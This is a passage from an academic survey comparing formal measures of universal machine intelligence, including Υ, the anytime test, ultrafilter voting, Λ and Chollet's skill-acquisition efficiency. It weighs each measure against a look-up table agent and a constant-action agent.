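Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, also treat intelligence as success across many environments, but they change which environments count. They wanted a test for any agent, however slow or fast, that an examiner could stop at any moment and still get an estimate, which they called an "anytime" test.

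Hernández-Orallo and Dowe first objected to using Υ as a sampling rule, because an examiner who draws environments according to their weights would get the same few simple ones again and again. By their rough count, the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 have about 95 per cent of the weight. A genius who was careless with very simple things would score badly. Hibbard had suggested leaving out every environment below some level of complexity, but they replied that it isn't clear where to set the level and that agents of low intelligence need simple environments. Their own test rules out repeats and adapts to the agent, so complex environments count for more than they do in Υ.

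Many environments, such as one that always gives the same reward, are also useless for comparing agents. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require environments to be *reward-sensitive*. Whatever the agent has done so far, there must be two ways of continuing, each at most n actions long, that lead to different total rewards. An agent can still make a mistake it cannot undo, but its later actions must still be able to affect its reward. Draughts fails this requirement because some positions are lost whatever the player does. It would pass if the score also depended on how long the player held out, so that losing in 45 moves scored higher than losing in 25.

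This rule also helps with reference machines. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors rely on a "hell" in which nothing the agent does can earn reward. A reward-sensitive environment can't contain a hell, so their construction no longer works as it stands.

To deal with slow environments, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaced K with a measure that adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its longest response time. If a 30-bit program's longest response takes 1,024 steps, its complexity is 30 + 10 = 40. An examiner can calculate this for a limited number of cycles, at least in principle, because a program that runs too long can no longer have the lowest total.

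The constant-action agent loses most of its advantage in this test. The machine that favoured it gave half of all the weight to the up game, in which going up is always rewarded. If the examiner doesn't allow repeats, that game comes up at most once, and the agent faces ordinary environments the rest of the time. But the up game is reward-sensitive, so someone could still rig the test with thousands of slightly different versions of it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe would like to avoid near-duplicates too, but they admit that a measure of similarity between environments would be hard to put into practice.

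A look-up table agent passes the test if its designer knew the environments in advance. Drawing new environments at random makes this harder. The test also adapts, so the better a table does, the sooner it is given environments it doesn't cover.

The main problem is that a more complex environment may not be harder. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment with two actions, in which one sequence of n actions leads to something complicated and every other sequence leads to something very simple. If n is 20, an agent that acts at random finds the complicated part about once in a million attempts. The examiner may keep raising the complexity while the agent still sees easy problems.

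They also disagree with Legg and Hutter about definitions. They think a general, formal test of intelligence provides a definition, although a definition doesn't automatically provide a test. This view brings back the problem Legg and Hutter illustrated with randomness. If intelligence means passing a finite test, an agent built only to pass that test is intelligent by definition.

### Let the environments vote

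Alexander drops numerical scores and asks only which of two agents is more intelligent. He treats each environment as a voter that supports whichever agent earns more reward there, or a tie if they earn the same. He ignores the margin, as chess ratings do, because every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that all its rewards are 10,000 times larger.

He then needed a way to count infinitely many votes. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, a rule that respects unanimity and judges each pair of candidates separately must make one voter a dictator. Alexander's three candidates are "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equal". With infinitely many voters, some rules have no dictator. Each corresponds to a *free ultrafilter*, which specifies the sets of environments that count as winning blocs.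 For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others wins, but not both. The environments common to two winning blocs also form a winning bloc, and a winning bloc still wins if more environments are added. "Free" means that no single environment can win alone. No finite group can win either, so all the environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less would together have no effect on the result.

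Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but also that no one can give a concrete example. We can therefore be sure of the result of comparing two agents only if the same agent wins in all but finitely many of the environments, or the two tie in all but finitely many, since every free ultrafilter then gives the same result. Alexander finds some consolation in this, because he thinks it partly vindicates scholars who say that intelligence can't be defined, while still allowing him to prove theorems about it.

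The choice of ultrafilter can also matter as much as the choice of reference machine. In infinitely many variations of the up game, always going up earns the most reward possible. Any infinite set of environments is a winning bloc under some free ultrafilter, so we can choose one that makes these variations a winning bloc, and under it no agent ranks above the agent that always goes up. Alexander accepts that different ultrafilters rank agents differently and suggests that they may represent different kinds of intelligence. That is reasonable, but we would need a way to tell which kind we were measuring.

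Alexander allows any natural number as an observation, so a finite look-up table can list only finitely many possible first observations. After any other first observation, the look-up table agent takes its default action forever. Under some ultrafilters, the environments with unlisted first observations form a winning bloc, so the look-up table agent ties with an agent that always takes that default action.

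Suppose an agent acts like AIXI if its first observation is an even number and like the constant-action agent if it is odd. Alexander proved that the ultrafilter method always ranks an agent combined in this way equal to one of its two members, and the ultrafilter determines which. This result is also odd, because one might expect the combined agent to rank between the two.

Alexander and Pedersen (2024) returned to numerical scores but questioned whether ordinary numbers are fine-grained enough. In one version of Legg and Hutter's measure, they found agents that all score 0 even though, in a certain sense, some outperform others. The problem disappears if scores can be hyperreal numbers, because agents that used to tie can then differ by an infinitesimal, a quantity greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Hyperreal scores help little with the look-up table agent,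 since its designer could already bring its score as close to the maximum as they liked, and they don't help with the choice of machine.

### Uncomputable environments and goals other than reward

Legg and Hutter included only environments that a computer could simulate. In *A Universal Intelligence Measure for Arithmetical Uncomputable Environments*, Oswald, Ferguson and Bringsjord (2024) proposed also including environments that no computer can simulate but that a formula of arithmetic can define. One such environment might show the agent a computer program in each cycle and reward it for correctly saying whether the program ever stops. No program can give the right answer in every case, so no program could run this environment.

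The extension still includes only countably many environments, because every formula is a finite string of symbols. One can therefore list the formulas and give them weights that shrink along the list. It is less clear why an agent's intelligence should depend on such environments if, as Legg and Hutter observed, no known law of physics requires them.

After this change, the look-up table agent could still score within ε of the maximum. The argument for this relies on the weights having a finite total and on no environment giving a reward of more than 1. It doesn't depend on whether anyone can compute the rewards. A finite table can list the right answers for the first thousand programs, even if nobody has a general method for finding them. The constant-action agent could also still score highly if someone can again choose weights that favour it.

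In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter replace reward with a *utility function*, which gives a value to each possible history. This is difficult because some of the agent's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.5 to what has happened so far and 0.2 to each of the two ways it might continue. One can treat the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance of what comes next, and they work out how to calculate expected utility on that basis.

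Their subject is how an agent should choose, so they don't offer a replacement for Υ. But one could build a measure from utilities, and the look-up table agent might then do much worse. With Legg and Hutter's bounded rewards, the reward still to come eventually shrinks towards zero, so a table can stop without losing much. A utility function can assign 1 to a history in which the agent keeps making new discoveries forever and 0 to any other. An agent whose table runs out then scores 0, however long the table was. The constant-action agent also scores 0 on this function, but it scores 1 on a function that assigns 1 to going up forever. Whoever builds the measure would therefore have to choose weights for the utility functions as well as for the environments.

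### Score beliefs and inference

Bringsjord and his colleagues would change what is measured. They start from Lambda (Λ), which *Introducing Λ for Measuring Cognitive Consciousness* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2019) presents as a measure of "cognitive consciousness". This term covers the structure and computation of states such as knowing, believing, intending and perceiving, but not what it feels like to be in them.

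To calculate Λ, one first writes down what the agent believes, knows, intends and so on as formulas in a formal logic. Each type of state then gets several numbers. The draft definition includes these:

- *Intensional complexity* concerns mental states about mental states. Each of us believes that you believe that we believe that Palo Alto is in California, which is a third-order belief and gives a value of 3.
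- *Quantificational complexity* counts the alternations between "for every" and "there is" in a formula. The definition of a limit in calculus has the form "for every … there is … such that for every …", so it counts as 3.
- *Extensional complexity* is a measure of depth that the draft lists without explaining.
- *Time complexity* is the greatest difference between the times mentioned in a formula. A belief that connects something on day 2 with something on day 7 gives a value of 5.

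Λ is therefore a table of numbers for an agent at a given time. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu illustrate it with an agent working through the doctrine of double effect, a principle about when one may do something that has a harmful side effect. The agent's beliefs have a quantificational complexity of 2, and its knowledge, intentions and obligations each have a complexity of 1. The draft has no rule for combining the numbers, so it can't rank an agent with deeper beliefs against one with more complex knowledge.

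Bringsjord and Govindarajulu expect Λ to make the power of AI systems rigorously measurable. They believe that cognitive consciousness gives people much of their control over the environment, and that a machine with a high Λ is "clearly a powerful machine". They also use Λ to explain why children under four or five usually fail the false-belief task, in which the child has to predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. Solving it requires forming beliefs about another person's beliefs.

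Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Oswald (2023) derived *universal cognitive intelligence* largely from Λ and the theory behind it, and also described infinite versions of Λ. Their chapter begins with a test in which a teacher says that "if p, then q" is false and asks whether p follows, with a proof. In standard logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so p follows. An agent that always says yes would answer correctly but fail the test because it gave no proof.

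Bringsjord (2025), in *Variegated Common Sense Versus the Science of Universal Intelligence*, draws on this work for what he calls universal common-sense intelligence. He makes his case with a story in which aliens offer to solve humanity's problems within an hour if they first get access to every corner of the world, including its computers. As a sample of their work, they hand over a cure for cancer and the value of an uncomputable function at 7, with a proof. The UN Secretary-General has one hour to decide, and his advisers may use only their own theories of intelligence. Bringsjord says Legg and Hutter would be almost useless as advisers, two logic-based researchers would do better, and his own theory, based on the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's, would produce a reasoned recommendation.

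The story identifies a hard case for learning from reward, because the decision happens once and nobody has experience of similar visitors. But Υ is a method for scoring agents, so it doesn't need to give advice. AIXI would be a fairer comparison because it chooses actions, although nobody could run it within the hour. Bringsjord's extended abstract doesn't include a formula, so we can't use his theory to score an agent. The aliens' number also shows the problem with judging an agent by an impressive answer. No program can calculate that function for every input, but a look-up table could contain its value at 7.

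Scoring beliefs and inference in formal logic favours agents built from formal logic. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu use a theorem prover and a planner that work directly with the formulas that Λ counts, so an agent built with these tools already has its beliefs in a form that can be scored. By contrast, insects score zero, and Bringsjord and Govindarajulu write that systems based purely on statistical machine learning also appear to have no cognitive consciousness, because nobody can find the required formulas inside them.

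Nobody has found such formulas inside a human brain either, so if only stored formulas count, it isn't clear how people get a score above zero. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu credit adults with third-order beliefs, and deny them to small children, on the basis of what each can do. They therefore need a reason not to accept the same evidence for a neural network that passes the same tests.

Counting stored formulas also makes a high score too easy to get. A programmer could give a trivial agent one sentence in which Ann believes that Bob believes that Ann believes, and so on a thousand times, that it is raining. Under the draft definition, the agent's intensional complexity might be about 1,000. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu could reply that to believe a sentence, an agent must draw the right conclusions from it as well as store it. This is sensible, but it makes Λ depend on a theory of belief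 as well as on the complexity of the formulas.

The look-up table agent's Λ depends on the same question. The agent has no beliefs in any ordinary sense, so its Λ should be zero, even if its table contains perfect proofs. If stored sentences count as beliefs, its Λ can be as high as its designer likes. The constant-action agent stores nothing, so its Λ is zero.

*Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues, 2012) starts with universal agents such as AIXI, which nobody can build, and treats perception, planning, attention, language and other human faculties as a helpful bias. This bias consists of prior expectations and search methods that make a universal agent more practical without limiting what it could eventually learn. On this view, cognition is a way to get good results with limited computing power, so there is no need to score it separately.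 However, the proposal concerns how to build agents, and wouldn't change the Υ of a look-up table agent that gets the same results without these faculties.

### Measure learning instead of results

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a designer can give a system skill through enough built-in knowledge or training. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Bennett (2025) regards this definition as derived from Legg and Hutter's.

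Chollet's formula takes a set of tasks and averages a score over them. In a slightly simplified form, the score for one task is:

w × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E), over every curriculum C that brings the system up to the required skill

A *curriculum* is a course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The factor w is the value that the assessor places on being able to do the task. The other three quantities are fractions of the information in the shortest adequate solution:

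- G, the *generalisation difficulty*, is the part of the solution that one can't get from the shortest program that handles the training examples.
- P, the *priors*, is the part that the system already had before training.
- E, the *experience*, is the relevant information that the system gained during training.

Suppose G is 0.8, so the training examples reveal only a fifth of the solution. A learner that starts with a tenth of the relevant information and gains another three-tenths scores 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 2. A look-up table agent that already contains the whole solution has P = 1 and E = 0, so it scores lower, at 0.8. On any task missing from the table, the agent never reaches the required skill, so no curriculum qualifies and its score is 0.

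The constant-action agent scores 0 on every task that requires any other action. When repeating its action is the right solution, a few training examples would normally make this obvious, so G is also close to 0. The agent could score well only if the assessor chose such tasks and gave no useful examples.

Chollet defines information by the length of the shortest program, so this measure also depends on a reference machine, and no one can calculate it exactly. But it uses ratios of program lengths, so the choice of machine matters less when programs are long. If the solution to a task is a million bits long, switching to a machine that adds 1,000 bits changes the solution's length by only 0.1 per cent. In Υ, the same 1,000 bits would divide an environment's weight by 2^1000. The choice of machine still matters for tasks with very short solutions.

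It is much harder to find out what a system knew beforehand. Of the 1,000 puzzles in the original ARC, 200 were confidential, so nobody could prepare a system for them specifically. This makes the score better evidence of generalisation, but it is still a measure of skill. Chollet's measure would require dividing it by the system's priors and experience, and nobody knows how much of the solution was already in the vast amount of text a language model was trained on.

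In *Defining intelligence*, the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024) make a related distinction, between intelligence and achievement or expertise, without a formula of this kind. They define intelligence, in people and machines, as the greatest capacity to complete *novel* goals successfully. When developers train a system on the kind of task it will later be tested on, a good result shows achievement or expertise. Schools make the same distinction when they test pupils on both the syllabus and reasoning. Gignac and Szodorai conclude that current AI shows more evidence of achievement and expertise than of intelligence.

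This is the clearest of the proposals about the look-up table agent. A goal that the table covers isn't novel to the agent, and for a novel goal it has only its default action. It can therefore achieve an enormous amount with practically no intelligence. The constant-action agent may occasionally complete a novel goal by luck, but that isn't enough to count as a capacity.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as novel. A puzzle may be new in its details but follow a pattern the system has seen thousands of times. If such a puzzle counts as familiar, few goals are novel to an educated adult, but if it counts as novel, a designer can make endless novel puzzles by changing the colours. Chollet's G is one attempt to measure how novel a task is, but calculating it requires knowing the shortest solutions.

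### Report a profile

One could report several results separately instead of looking for a better single number. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe the philosophical disagreement behind this choice. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, with no common scale. Legg and Hutter are among the realists, because adding up weighted rewards assumes that success in different environments can be compared. Oldenburg and colleagues also classify ARC as a realist test.

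Pluralists point to the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far it has gone and in which direction. In a forest full of obstacles this would work badly, and it would be better to use landmarks. The pluralists conclude that neither method is best in general. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a route under uncertainty, and differ only in how they do it. Pluralists answer that this "problem" exists only in the mind of the researcher, since the ant merely follows chemical cues that helped its ancestors to survive. (That describes ants on a scent trail better than the desert ant.)

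Υ doesn't require the ant to have a concept of route planning, because an environment can reward it for getting home. The pluralists' example is still a problem for Υ. The ant's method scores higher in deserts and the other method scores higher in forests, so their overall ranking depends on how much weight each environment gets. Realists need to justify those weights without appealing to the needs of a particular animal.

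A serious drawback of strict pluralism is that it makes every surviving species intelligent, because it counts a way of thinking as intelligent whenever it works in its own surroundings. Oldenburg and colleagues accept that the word then no longer distinguishes anything. A strict pluralist would also have to reject comparisons of a program's faculties with a person's, which the Minimal Cognitive Grid depends on.

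A profile can be used without revising the formal science of intelligence. Oldenburg and colleagues note that someone may believe in one universal kind of intelligence and still use separate tests, because nobody has a workable universal measure. Similarly, in human testing, Legg and Hutter recount that David Wechsler wanted his tests to produce both an overall IQ and a profile of the person's performance in different areas.

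Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's work suggests that an examiner can make a profile from rewards by restricting the test to one class of environments at a time. For example, if actions affect the rewards but not what the agent observes next, the test measures prediction without planning. Mazes, board games and environments with other agents could each have a separate score. The profile could list these scores beside the agent's mechanisms and how much it had to learn. For the look-up table agent, it would show high rewards in the environments its table covers, no learning and no resemblance to a natural mind. For the constant-action agent, it would show poor results almost everywhere, except in any class that happened to reward its action.

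Realists can reply that this only postpones the choice of weights. If one agent is at least as good as another on every line of the profile, we can prefer it without weighting anything. Otherwise, anyone choosing between them must decide which lines matter more. The choice of lines also affects how good an agent looks, since a profile with five lines for language and one for movement favors a language model. But people with different purposes can at least apply different weights to the same profile, which they can't do once an examiner has reduced it to a single number.

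Gignac and Szodorai suggest a way to test part of the dispute empirically. They think abilities are multidimensional in both people and machines, and they describe artificial general intelligence as whatever performance on different tasks has in common across systems. If systems that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others, an overall score summarises something real. Such a result would hold only for the systems tested. A hundred similar language models might show a strong general factor that disappears when the sample also includes chess computers, robots and look-up tables.

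### The two agents under each proposal

| Proposal | Look-up table agent | Constant-action agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep Υ | As close to the maximum as one likes | Close to the maximum on a machine that favours its action |
| Anytime test | Passes in environments it covers, then fails | Poor, unless the environments favour its action |
| Comparison by ultrafilter | Depends on the ultrafilter, and may tie with a constant-action agent | Depends on the ultrafilter, and is unbeaten under some |
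| Hyperreal scores | Still close to the maximum | Still depends on the machine |
| Uncomputable environments | Still close to the maximum | Still depends on the weights |
| Utilities other than reward | Fails if the utility requires endless new discoveries | Depends on which utility functions count |
| Λ and universal cognitive intelligence | Zero, unless stored sentences count as beliefs | Zero |
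| Efficiency in acquiring skills | Below an efficient learner on tasks it covers, zero on others | Zero or close to it on most tasks |
| Capacity for novel goals | High achievement, practically no intelligence | Occasional luck |
| Profile | High rewards where covered, no learning, no likeness to a mind | Poor almost everywhere |
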